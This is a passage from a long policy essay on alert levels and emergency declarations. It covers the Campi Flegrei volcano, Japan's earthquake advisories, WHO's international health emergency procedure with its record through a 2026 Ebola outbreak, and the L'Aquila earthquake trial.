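At Campi Flegrei, where the authorities moved 40,000 people in the 1980s, the ground has been rising again for years. Italy uses four colors to show the alert level there. Green means ordinary activity, and the other three normally correspond to phases called attention, pre-alarm and alarm. The national civil protection department sets the color, usually on the advice of an expert panel, the Major Risks Commission. In the alarm phase, everyone in the most exposed zone has to leave, which is about 500,000 people according to Regione Campania's *Campi Flegrei*.

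Blitz Quotidiano's *Campi Flegrei, cosa cambia con l’allerta arancione* reports that Campi Flegrei's alert level rose from green to yellow in 2012. Yellow mainly requires close monitoring and a review of emergency plans. In autumn 2023 the commission told the government to prepare for a possible rapid move to a higher level, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Campi Flegrei, Musumeci*. But the level was still yellow in March 2025, when a local mayor quoted by Road TV Italia left talks in Rome about revising the scale.

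The authorities used some of that time to prepare. In September 2024 Naples considered a plan to move 286,000 of its residents within 72 hours, according to Cronache della Campania's *Bradyseism Campi Flegrei, here is the evacuation plan for Naples* (2024). National exercises followed that October and in autumn 2025. Dipartimento della Protezione Civile's *EXE Flegrei Exercise 2025* (2025) announced that the later exercise would test the assembly area at the port of Naples.

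Italy also changed the scale. Dipartimento della Protezione Civile's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività del vulcano* (2025) divides yellow and orange into two steps each. For each level, the new table lists the volcano's condition, the expected changes in measurements, the likelihood of an eruption, how long the level may last and the possible dangers. This adds some of the information Papale wants while keeping the colors. According to the explanatory text, the level can jump to red from any other. The decree came 17 months after the commission asked for a revision in May 2024, which is far too slow to fix a scale during a crisis.

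Zazoom's *Allerta vulcanica ai Campi Flegrei cosa significano i livelli e le fasi* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, says that by August 2026 the official description of Campi Flegrei was "medium disequilibrium". Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), dated 1 December, puts the uplift since January 2025 at about 34 centimeters. The ground was rising by about 10 millimeters a month, half the preliminary rate in Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2025) from late October 2025. The observatory located 61 earthquakes in the last full week of November, compared with 178 in a week of October 2025. It saw nothing to suggest a significant change in the short term, but gas emissions near the Solfatara crater remained high.

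The main harm to residents so far has come from earthquakes, not an eruption. The strongest earthquake in the observatory's account of the summer, on 31 July 2026, had a magnitude of 4.7. In November the government published a decree providing a billion euros over ten years, housing grants and a commissioner until 2036, according to Montagna's *Bradisismo, pubblicato il Decreto Campi Flegrei* (2026). Residents' committees called it insufficient the next day, Cronaca Flegrea reported in *Decreto Campi Flegrei, i cittadini non ci stanno «Provvedimento insufficiente»* (2026).

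American officials told Fearnley and Beaven that people stop noticing an alert level that never changes, and Campi Flegrei has been at yellow long enough for children to grow up with it. Lowering the level just to regain attention would be wrong while the ground is still rising. The new half-steps let officials announce that conditions have worsened without raising the level to orange, but residents now have more steps to learn, and no eruption has yet tested the new system.

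### Japan's one-week advisories

Japan has built stages around much smaller probabilities. The Nankai Trough, off the country's southwestern coast, produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, with tsunamis that can reach some towns within minutes. An earthquake of about magnitude 6.8 or more in the area, or an unusual slow slip on the fault, starts an investigation by a panel of seismologists. The Japan Meteorological Agency then has three main choices:

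- It ends the investigation without further action.
- It issues an advisory, typically after an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more. For a week, people should check their supplies and escape routes and be ready to leave, but otherwise carry on as usual.
- It issues a warning, after an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary. People who could not outrun a tsunami should leave for a week, and a further week of extra caution follows.

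The probabilities come from counting past earthquakes. Of 1,437 earthquakes worldwide of magnitude 7 or more, six (about 0.4%) were followed by a giant earthquake nearby within a week. For earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, the share was about 7%. The government therefore asks for a quick check when the odds are one in several hundred. When they are roughly one in fifteen, it asks for evacuation, but only of people who would have no time to escape later. It chose a period of one week partly because of how long people said they could put up with the disruption, and the danger continues after that.

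The agency issued its first Nankai Trough advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. In a government survey the year before, fewer than a third of respondents had known about the system, and many people had to work out what "carry on as usual" meant at the height of the holiday season. The prime minister canceled a trip to Central Asia, some bullet trains slowed down, and shoppers stocked up on water and rice. The resort town of Shirahama closed its beaches for the week and put its losses at about 500 million yen. The advisory ended on 15 August without a giant earthquake. In January 2025 the agency investigated another earthquake off Kyushu, but found it too small for an advisory and closed the matter the same night.

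A separate system covers the coast from Hokkaido to Chiba, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck two days before the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011. It has one stage, an advisory calling for a week of readiness without evacuation. The agency puts the chance of a giant earthquake during that week at about 1%. The first advisory followed a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori on 8 December 2025. It covered 182 municipalities and expired a week later, again without a giant earthquake.

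Two quiet weeks are likely at these odds, so they cannot show whether the probabilities are right. But the experience of 2024 shows that a mild request can have expensive effects when each town and company decides for itself what to do. Shirahama may have been right to close its beaches, since swimmers have little time to reach high ground, but the national advice had not settled in advance whether beaches should close.

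### Rules for building the stages

In *Early warning systems for pandemics* (2020), written in the first months of COVID-19, Carina Fearnley and the geographer Deborah Dixon argued that governments designing alert scales for the virus should learn from natural hazards, where warnings depend on communication between those who assess a danger and those who have to respond. They argued by analogy, but two alert scales from that spring provide a rough test of one part of their argument.

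New Zealand announced four alert levels on 21 March 2020, each with rules for work, schools and travel, and went from level 2 to a national lockdown at level 4 in four days. Britain introduced five levels in May. Under the published description, restrictions would stay in place at level 4, but schools in England began to reopen on 1 June while the level was still 4. After that, people could not tell from the level what the government wanted them to do. New Zealand's scale was easier to follow because officials had settled what each level required and kept to it. The country's better results do not prove that its scale was better, because it also had few cases and closed its borders early.

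Only some of the actions agreed in advance should be automatic. Telephone calls, extra monitoring and standby buses are cheap enough to start without a meeting. An evacuation costs so much that an accountable official should still give the order. This would also address Papale's complaint about scientists deciding by accident. Officials can settle beforehand which places to evacuate first, where people would go and who would pay.

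The early steps should be cheap and easy to reverse, because most of them will turn out to be unnecessary. Pinatubo's first evacuation zone and Japan's request to check supplies were both. Designers should also consider the indirect harm a step can do. The second road out of Mammoth Lakes would have been useful in any emergency, but it still helped end a political career. Shirahama could reopen its beaches after a week, but it had already lost the holiday week's visitors.

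Officials also need permission to skip alert levels. Mauna Loa's alert level went straight from Advisory to Warning, and at Ontake in 2014 the Japanese agency went from level 1 to level 3 after the eruption had begun. If officials may start the evacuation plan only after completing every earlier stage, they will lose time when they have the least to spare. For the same reason, they have to prepare for the highest level while the alert is still low.

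Lowering the alert level needs rules too, because a volcano can go quiet just before it erupts. At Long Valley and Pinatubo, scientists had to keep the level up for a fixed time after activity declined. Japan's advisories expire on a set date, which suits a danger that fades steadily after the first earthquake.

Relaxing the response is harder in an epidemic than at a volcano. When a government eases its measures against a virus, people meet more often and infections can grow again, whereas lowering a volcanic alert does not make magma rise. The government therefore has to ease its measures one step at a time and wait long enough between steps to see the effect of each. With COVID-19 that took weeks, because people fell ill days after infection and reached the hospital later still.

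## Giving someone the power to declare an emergency

Stages agreed in advance are no use unless somebody has the authority to move from one to the next. At a volcano, an observatory or a government usually has that authority, and the people it warns live in the same country. An epidemic can spread through countries whose governments distrust each other, and the government where it begins may prefer not to report it. Almost every country has therefore agreed, in the International Health Regulations (IHR), that the Director-General of WHO can declare an international emergency, although the Director-General cannot make any government act on the declaration.

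### From a local report to a declaration

The current regulations date from 2005. The older ones covered only a few named diseases, so they were of little use when SARS, a new disease, spread from China in 2003. Declaring an emergency now takes five steps.

1. A government that finds an unusual outbreak checks it against the four criteria in Annex 2 of the regulations: serious impact, unusual character, risk of international spread and risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the outbreak meets at least two, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, it must report even a single case.
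2. WHO may also hear of an outbreak from doctors or the press. It then asks the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
3. If the Director-General thinks the event is an emergency, he or she consults the affected government. When they agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. When they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether to declare.
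4. The Director-General makes the final decision.
5. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed.

Under the definition of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), an event need only "potentially" require a coordinated international response, so a small outbreak can qualify if it could become a large one.

The Director-General picks the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be someone the affected country has nominated. That country can present its case to the committee but cannot ask to postpone the meeting.

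The old regulations said that WHO "may" tell other countries about an outbreak if the affected government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough. The 2024 amendments, set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), changed "may" to "should".

The regulations define temporary recommendations as non-binding advice. A country may go further than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds. If it turns travelers or goods away, or holds them for more than 24 hours, it has to inform WHO within 48 hours, explain its reasons and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the country to reconsider, but there is no penalty for refusing.

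### The pandemic emergency level

For 20 years the regulations had only one level of emergency. WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, and on 11 March the Director-General also called it a pandemic. The word "pandemic" had no legal meaning in the regulations, but many governments responded more strongly to it than to the formal declaration.

Since 19 September 2025 the regulations have included a higher level, the pandemic emergency. The Director-General declares it by the same procedure, and a PHEIC has to meet four further conditions to qualify:

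- A communicable disease is spreading widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and better coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

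A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so WHO doesn't have to wait until hospitals are full. The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2025, uses the same definition. For countries that join the treaty, a declaration will therefore have legal effects beyond those under the regulations.

The new level does not address what had troubled WHO's advisers most, the lack of an intermediate level below a full emergency. A panel that reviewed the response to Ebola in West Africa suggested one in 2015, and the COVID-19 committee asked for one in January 2020, but governments rejected a proposed "early action alert" of this kind during the negotiations. At Pinatubo and in Japan, the less disruptive early stages were among the most useful parts of the scale. WHO can still publish notices and send help before it declares an emergency, but it has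 no formal lower level of alert.

### The record since 2009

WHO has declared nine emergencies, and each has drawn complaints.

| Declared | Disease | Evidence at the time | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | H1N1 influenza | 18 confirmed cases in Mexico and a few in the United States; 59 deaths among pneumonia patients in Mexico City | WHO exaggerated the danger, and some of its advisers had ties to drug companies |
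| 5 May 2014 | Polio | Virus circulating in ten countries, three of which had recently exported it | The emergency has never ended |
| 8 August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths in four countries | Months late |
| 1 February 2016 | Zika | Clusters of babies in Brazil with abnormally small heads; a link to the virus suspected but unproven | WHO ended it too early, that November |
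| 17 July 2019 | Ebola in Kivu, Democratic Republic of the Congo | About 2,500 cases and 1,700 deaths; a first case in the city of Goma | The committee had advised against it three times |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | About 7,700 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries | A week late |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox | More than 16,000 cases in 75 countries; five deaths | The committee had not agreed |
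| 14 August 2024 | Mpox | More than 15,000 cases and 537 deaths that year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo; a new strain in four neighboring countries | Supplies arrived slowly |
| 17 May 2026 | Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 8 confirmed and 246 suspected cases in one Congolese province; 2 confirmed cases in Uganda | Health authorities had detected it late |

The polio emergency does not fit the rules well. Temporary recommendations are not supposed to continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after a declaration. But the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* reports that the Director-General extended the polio recommendations again in May 2026, after the committee's 45th meeting.

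### Influenza in 2009

When Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first emergency, Mexico City had counted more than 850 people with pneumonia, of whom 59, or about 7%, had died. That is an alarming death rate for influenza, but the count included only people ill enough for doctors to notice, and nobody knew how many others had caught the virus and recovered at home.

On 11 June 2009 WHO also moved to phase 6, the top of a separate scale for influenza pandemics. The phases measured how widely a virus was spreading, regardless of how dangerous it was. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. The illness turned out to be mild for most people. France had ordered 94 million doses and used about 6 million.

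Critics accused WHO of inventing a pandemic. They pointed out that in May 2009 WHO had removed a phrase from one of its web pages that described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on antiviral drugs had received money from the drugs' manufacturers. WHO was also keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, which it said was to protect them from outside pressure. Parliamentarians in the Council of Europe said the whole process badly lacked transparency.

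In 2011, an independent review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It noted that the formal definition of the pandemic phases had depended on spread, not severity. But it criticized WHO for keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret and for having no consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity.

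The charge of exaggeration is weak against the April declaration, because a new virus had reached two countries and people were dying. That met the definition of an emergency whatever happened next. Researchers later estimated that the pandemic killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, an unusually large share of them under 65. The criticism of phase 6 is stronger. By June doctors knew that most cases were mild, and WHO told governments so, but the scale had the same top level for mild and severe pandemics, and large contracts depended on reaching it.

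The secrecy did lasting damage. No one showed that a payment had changed a decision, but outsiders could not check while the committee members' names were secret. WHO now publishes the names, and the amended regulations require the Director-General to tell governments who sat on the committee and what it advised. The affair also gave another reason for distrust to people who already distrusted influenza campaigns because of the American swine flu vaccination program of 1976.

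### Waiting for the committee

After 2009 WHO's leaders had reason to fear another false alarm. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, and in June the aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency that month and worried that it would anger the affected countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. Chan declared the emergency in August. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

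Large amounts of foreign aid followed within weeks of the declaration. Some of it would probably have come anyway, because two American aid workers had fallen ill in late July and the epidemic was suddenly in the news everywhere. Still, officials who postponed a warning out of concern for West Africa's economies did not help those economies by waiting.

In the next large Ebola epidemic, in the Kivu region of the eastern Congo, the committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019 and advised against a declaration each time. By the June meeting, the virus had spread to Uganda. The acting chair said the committee saw little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, since neighboring countries might close their borders. A month later, after a case in Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda, the committee recommended a declaration.

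The COVID-19 committee split when it met on 22 January 2020. China had reported more than 500 cases, and a few travelers had fallen ill in other countries. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who had succeeded Chan, asked the members to continue the next day, but they were still divided. Some objected that the regulations forced them to choose between a full emergency and nothing. While they were meeting, China closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Tedros waited another week, until the committee agreed, to declare an emergency.

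An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the WHO's director-general could have declared COVID-19 an emergency on 22 January 2020. It also found that most governments did little in the month after he declared it. An earlier declaration might have saved a week, but only in countries that would have acted on it.

Tedros acted differently over mpox in 2022, declaring an emergency even though nine members of the committee opposed it and six supported it. It was the first time a Director-General had declared one without the committee's agreement. Opponents argued that the disease was rarely fatal outside Africa, that it was spreading mainly among men who have sex with men, and that a declaration might add to the stigma those men faced. Supporters replied that the outbreak met the definition of an emergency.

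This disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the procedure. The regulations describe a declaration as the Director-General's finding that an event meets a definition. Committee members have often treated it as a choice, to be made only if it would do more good than harm. If it is a finding, the committee was wrong about Kivu in June 2019, because Ebola had already crossed a border. If it is a choice, the committee's advice was defensible, but virologists and epidemiologists have no special expertise in judging how neighboring governments will react. It would be better for the committee to advise only on whether an event meets the definition, and for the Director-General to answer publicly for any decision to wait.

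### Ebola in May 2026

In 2026 Tedros went further and declared an emergency before the committee had met. Laboratories first confirmed the outbreak on Friday 15 May, according to PBS's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda a global health emergency*, and he made the declaration early on Sunday 17 May.

The published reasons are in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in Ituri, a province in the northeast of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, could have been a local outbreak, but WHO listed several signs that it was much larger:

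- Eight of the first 13 samples, from various areas, tested positive. If the disease had been rare among the sick people there, most samples would have been negative.
- Two travelers from the Congo tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, within 24 hours of each other, and investigators found no link between them. Few infected people make such a journey, so two unconnected arrivals suggested many more cases at home.
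- At least four health workers had died, apparently after catching the virus at work.
- Clusters of unexplained deaths were appearing across the province.

There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus that causes most Ebola epidemics. According to the statement, the event did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

It contained one error, which WHO corrected the same day. The first version mentioned a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital. A second test was negative, so WHO changed the text and added a note at the end with the old and new wording. By contrast, on Guadeloupe in 1976, an official bulletin still reported glass in the ash two days after the prefect had learned there was none.

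WHO (2026) published Tedros's explanation to journalists on 20 May. He had consulted the health ministers of both countries, then declared the emergency before the committee met because action was urgent. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. This order fits the wording of step 3 above, under which the committee advises on recommendations when the affected governments already agree. But another paragraph of the same article requires a Director-General to consider the committee's advice, among other things, before deciding. A government that disliked a declaration could use that paragraph to challenge it, but the question did not matter in practice here because the committee agreed within two days.

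The epidemic went on growing for months.

| Date | Confirmed cases in the Congo | Deaths | WHO's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 May | 8 | 80 suspected | Emergency declared |
| 19–20 May | 51 | 139 suspected | Committee agrees |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | Emergency continued in August |
| 17–18 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | Emergency continued |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | New recommendations issued on 25 November |

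The Congo confirmed about 68 new Ebola cases a day from early September to mid-November, and about 62 a day over the next two weeks. The epidemic was no longer accelerating, but daily cases had barely fallen. It was already the second largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the one in West Africa. The September figures come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the mid-November figures from WHO (2026), and the latest from a later notice in the series, also titled *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

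### What an early declaration could do

Tedros declared the emergency with eight confirmed cases in the Congo. Chan had waited until there were more than 1,000 in West Africa, and there were about 2,400 in Kivu when that emergency was declared. Some things did happen quickly. WHO released another $3.4 million from its contingency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million. Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people. Five days after the declaration, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gave governments detailed recommendations, with separate lists for the two affected countries, their neighbors and all other countries.

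It is hard to say how much of this depended on the declaration. Uganda, with two patients in intensive care in its capital, might have postponed the celebrations anyway. The money was also small compared with what the response came to need. Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026) reports that by late November, WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the next six months or so would require $1.58 billion. Donors may not meet an appeal on that scale. According to PBS, experts said the mpox declaration of 2024 had done little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly.

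The declaration was early relative to the first positive test, but a WHO officer told journalists that the virus had probably been spreading for a couple of months by then. In *WHO*, a news report from the briefing of 20 May, Anderson (2026) explains why nobody had noticed. The early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in the area. The usual Ebola test detects a different species of the virus, so samples from infected people came back negative. The only Congolese laboratory able to identify the Bundibugyo virus was in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometers away. Fighting had also driven everyone, including health workers, from the clinics.

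Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, complained that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' own surveillance and does not replace it. He was right about how the regulations divide the work. But the system has a weakness, because even the most careful Director-General can't declare an emergency over a virus that no one has tested for.

A declaration could not supply a vaccine either. In May the most promising candidate was six to nine months from being available even for trials. Another candidate might have been ready for trials sooner, but no animal studies yet supported it. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that the committee was still calling for faster trials at the end of November.

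Uganda's experience shows how much depended on local conditions. The same declaration started the emergency in both Uganda and the Congo, with much the same recommendations for each. On 22 May Uganda still had only two confirmed cases, both linked to travel from affected parts of the Congo, and investigators had found no further spread among the patients' contacts. More cases followed, but none after 16 July, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commended the government for controlling the virus quickly.

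Uganda was at peace, had ended several earlier Ebola outbreaks, and had a few infections that it could trace. The Congo started with hundreds of suspected cases in a war zone. Health workers there have to check for 21 days on everyone who has met a patient, so that they can isolate anyone who falls ill at once. WHO reports that in the eight weeks to early December, they reached between 79% and 84% of these contacts each week, against a target of 95%. Of the 720 people who died in the three weeks before mid-November, 452 died outside treatment centers, where they could infect the people caring for them.

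The declaration applied to both countries, so it cannot explain why one did so much better. It may have helped both, and nobody knows how many people would have died in the Congo if WHO had waited until July. Kenya and Nigeria also confirmed cases, but by mid-November both had begun counting the 42 days without a new case that are required before a country can declare its outbreak over. That is some evidence that warned and prepared countries can stop an imported virus while the epidemic continues at its source.

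### Punishing the country that reports

Fear of travel and trade bans has been a factor in most of these decisions, and it affects governments well before WHO becomes involved. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, and the government reported it at once. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. Tests of stored Dutch samples soon confirmed that the variant had already reached Europe by then. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants.

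The cost-loss threshold shows how this affects a government's incentives. Suppose a hypothetical country has a cluster of unexplained deaths with a 5% chance of becoming an epidemic. If the country reports the cluster early and the epidemic comes, foreign help will save it $1 billion.

| Who is deciding | Cost of reporting | Loss that early help prevents | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
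| The government, if nobody imposes bans | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| The government, if others impose bans | $200 million | $1 billion | 20% |
| Everyone together, with the bans | $200 million | $10 billion | 2% |

The government should report when the danger reaches 5% if no bans would follow, but if they would, it does better for itself by staying silent until 20%, when help may come too late. The last row adds $9 billion of losses that early help would prevent in other countries. Counting those losses, the world as a whole would benefit from the report even with the bans, but the reporting country would bear almost all of the bans' cost.

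In its May statement WHO told countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. It argued that these measures have no basis in science, push people toward unmonitored crossings and hinder the response. Instead, it called for health checks on travelers leaving the affected countries and said patients and their contacts should not travel abroad except for medical evacuation. Anderson reports that by 20 May the United States had nevertheless banned citizens of the Congo and Uganda from entering. At the time, Uganda had two known cases, and WHO had just thanked both governments for their frankness.

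WHO's claim that bans have no scientific basis is too sweeping. New Zealand and Australia kept COVID-19 largely out for well over a year with closed borders and strict quarantine. The argument about unmonitored crossings is much stronger for the Congo, which has long land borders that people cross every day to trade or to escape fighting. WHO worded its recommendations of 22 May more carefully, writing that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time". That wording leaves room for different advice about another disease.

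A ban that protects the country imposing it can still make everyone less safe later, if it leads the next government that finds a suspicious cluster to delay reporting it. Compensation could encourage governments to report sooner. If other countries covered $190 million of the $200 million in the example, the threshold for reporting would fall back to 1%. The 2024 amendments created a mechanism to coordinate existing funds for health systems, but did not create a fund to repay countries for trade and tourism lost after an honest report.

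### What makes a declaration legitimate

WHO's authority to declare emergencies comes from governments. They adopted the regulations, elect the Director-General for a five-year term, and gave that person a narrow power to determine that an emergency exists and offer advice. The narrowness helps explain why so many countries accepted it. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a body that could close a border or order a company to stop training an AI model.

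One person can make the final decision quickly, and governments know whom to blame. A few members can hold up a committee that must agree, as happened in January 2020. But one person may be easier to pressure. The Director-General needs the affected government's cooperation to get investigators into the country, and WHO gets most of its money from voluntary contributions. Critics accused Tedros of being too deferential to China in January 2020 because he needed its cooperation. No published evidence shows that this need determined his decision, but he was praising China's openness while Chinese officials were withholding information.

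Publishing the reasons for a decision is a partial safeguard. The 2026 statement gives evidence for each part of the definition, so a reader can dispute a particular part. In 2022 WHO published the arguments on both sides of the committee's split. Conflict-of-interest rules also help, but only if outsiders can see who the advisers are, as WHO learned in 2009. The rules can't exclude everyone with a connection to industry, because many of the people who know most about vaccines have worked on them. Members can disclose such ties and stay out of related decisions.

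Governments often accept WHO's right to declare an emergency and then ignore its advice. During the West African Ebola epidemic, dozens of countries imposed travel measures that went beyond WHO's recommendations, and Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries. None was penalized. Penalties would have made the recommendations more effective, but far fewer governments would have agreed to the International Health Regulations.

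### The sovereignty objection

Some governments think that WHO already has too much power. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, when Rubio and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that they would give WHO undue influence over American health policy. It left WHO in January 2026. President Trump's order to withdraw had also cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, its lack of independence from its members' politics and the size of the American contribution. The previous American administration had started the amendment process by proposing a broad package of changes in January 2022.

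As a claim about the law, the objection is wrong. The regulations affirm that states have the sovereign right to make their own health laws, and WHO can't order a state to impose a lockdown, run a vaccination campaign or keep its borders open. The American entry ban of May 2026 went against WHO's advice, and nothing in the regulations could stop it.

A better version of the objection concerns influence. In 2009 WHO's announcement activated vaccine contracts that cost taxpayers large sums, though their own governments had signed them. Companies, courts and voters may also treat WHO's advice as the standard of reasonable behavior, so a government that departs from it may lose political support. Amendments to the International Health Regulations also bind every country that does not reject them within ten months, even if its parliament has not voted. Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments,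 and seven of them, including Germany and Canada, did so because they needed more time for approval at home. Their complaint about the procedure is reasonable, and a longer deadline would largely resolve it.

Governments can limit the influence of a WHO declaration themselves, by writing contracts and laws that require a national decision before it has any effect. A country that leaves the WHO still needs warnings from abroad. Control over its own health policy is less useful if its neighbors can hide an epidemic until it arrives, and the International Health Regulations legally require those neighbors to report it.

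Because of the rejections, if the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency now, only some countries would be bound by the regulations that include this category. Others would still be under an older version without it, and the United States would not belong to the organization making the declaration.

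## Informing the public and answering for the outcome at L'Aquila

An authority that decides not to raise an alarm still has to tell frightened people something. On 31 March 2009 a senior Italian official told the residents of L'Aquila, a city in the central Apennines, that months of small earthquakes posed no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged the official and six scientists with manslaughter, and the courts spent years deciding who was responsible for people staying indoors that night.

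### From the first shocks to 6 April

*Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (Crispi, 2018) counts about 50 earthquakes near L'Aquila in January 2009, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. Walls cracked and schools closed several times. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, was measuring radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, and announced that a strong earthquake was coming. At least two of his predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, an international commission's report, found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

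On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection agency tried to calm people by announcing that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake, one of the strongest so far, struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national civil protection department, telephoned the regional councillor Daniela Stati to complain that nobody should promise such a thing. Investigators recorded the call, and *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes it at length. Bertolaso told Stati that he would send the country's best earthquake experts to L'Aquila as a "media move" to reassure people. He said the experts would say that a hundred shocks of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy, so there would never be a big one.

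A swarm of small earthquakes raises the chance of a large one, and it releases too little energy to prevent it. Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a hundred earthquakes of magnitude 4 release only as much as one of magnitude 5.3. About 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 would be needed to match the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that devastated L'Aquila.

The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March as the Major Risks Commission, which also advises on Campi Flegrei. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the shocks were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, said that L'Aquila would have a large earthquake sooner or later and that the only defense was to strengthen buildings and plan better. Nobody asked about emergency plans, and Imperiale and Vanclay's interviewees said the city had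 none. At the end, Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would let her reassure the public.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, reassured the public in a television interview that was recorded a few hours before the meeting and broadcast afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. He said scientists had told him there was no danger because the shocks were continuously discharging energy, and that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. Viewers that evening could easily have mistaken his remarks for the commission's conclusion. De Bernardinis did not correct those remarks at the press conference after the meeting.

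Many families in L'Aquila traditionally left the house after a strong shock and waited outside in case a stronger one followed. On the night of 5 April, shocks came at 10:48 p.m. and 12:39 a.m., but many people stayed indoors. The main earthquake came at 3:32 a.m. It killed 309 people, injured about 1,600 and drove more than 65,000 from their homes.

### What the prosecutors had to prove

Prosecutors charged the seven with assessing the risk in an "approximate, generic and ineffective" way and giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information, according to the indictment, which the judgment of the Tribunale di L'Aquila reproduces in full. They said the seven had contradicted themselves by calling earthquakes unpredictable while also giving people reason to expect that no strong one would come. Many news reports wrongly said that Italy was trying scientists for failing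 to predict an earthquake.

The indictment named 37 people who had died and five who had been injured, and claimed that they had stayed indoors solely because of the reassurance. To connect a death to the defendants, the court had to establish three things about that person:

- The person had heard the official statements and found them reassuring.
- The statements had been decisive in the choice to stay indoors that night.
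- Without them, the person would have gone out after the earlier shocks and would still have been outside at 3:32.

The last point was not trivial, since it meant staying outdoors for almost three hours on an April night in the mountains. Most of the evidence came from relatives and friends, who described how the victim used to respond to a shock and how that had changed after 31 March. According to Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter*, defense lawyers objected that such memories can be unreliable.

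They also argued that the victims were adults who had made up their own minds, so nobody else could have caused their decisions. According to Crispi, this did not persuade the judges because a statement can help cause a decision without taking away a person's freedom, if it gives the person a reason for the choice. But the judges disagreed about how to prove such an influence. Marco Billi, the trial judge, relied on a theory, presented by an anthropologist for the prosecution, that authoritative statements shape how a community understands a danger. The appeal judges did not accept the theory as science because nobody had tested it or established how often it was wrong. They relied instead on the common experience that people tend to trust officials who cite scientists, and then checked whether each victim's habits had changed.

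This checking excluded many of the deaths. Billi convicted the defendants over 29 of the 37, and the appeal judges accepted the connection to De Bernardinis's words in only 13 of those 29. The method was careful, but nobody can know what any of those 13 people would have done if De Bernardinis had given no interview.

### Three judgments

On 22 October 2012 Billi sentenced all seven defendants to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He agreed that no one could have predicted the earthquake, according to Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013). Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that in his 943-page explanation of the verdict, he called the defendants' guilt particularly serious because they had taken part uncritically in Bertolaso's media operation.

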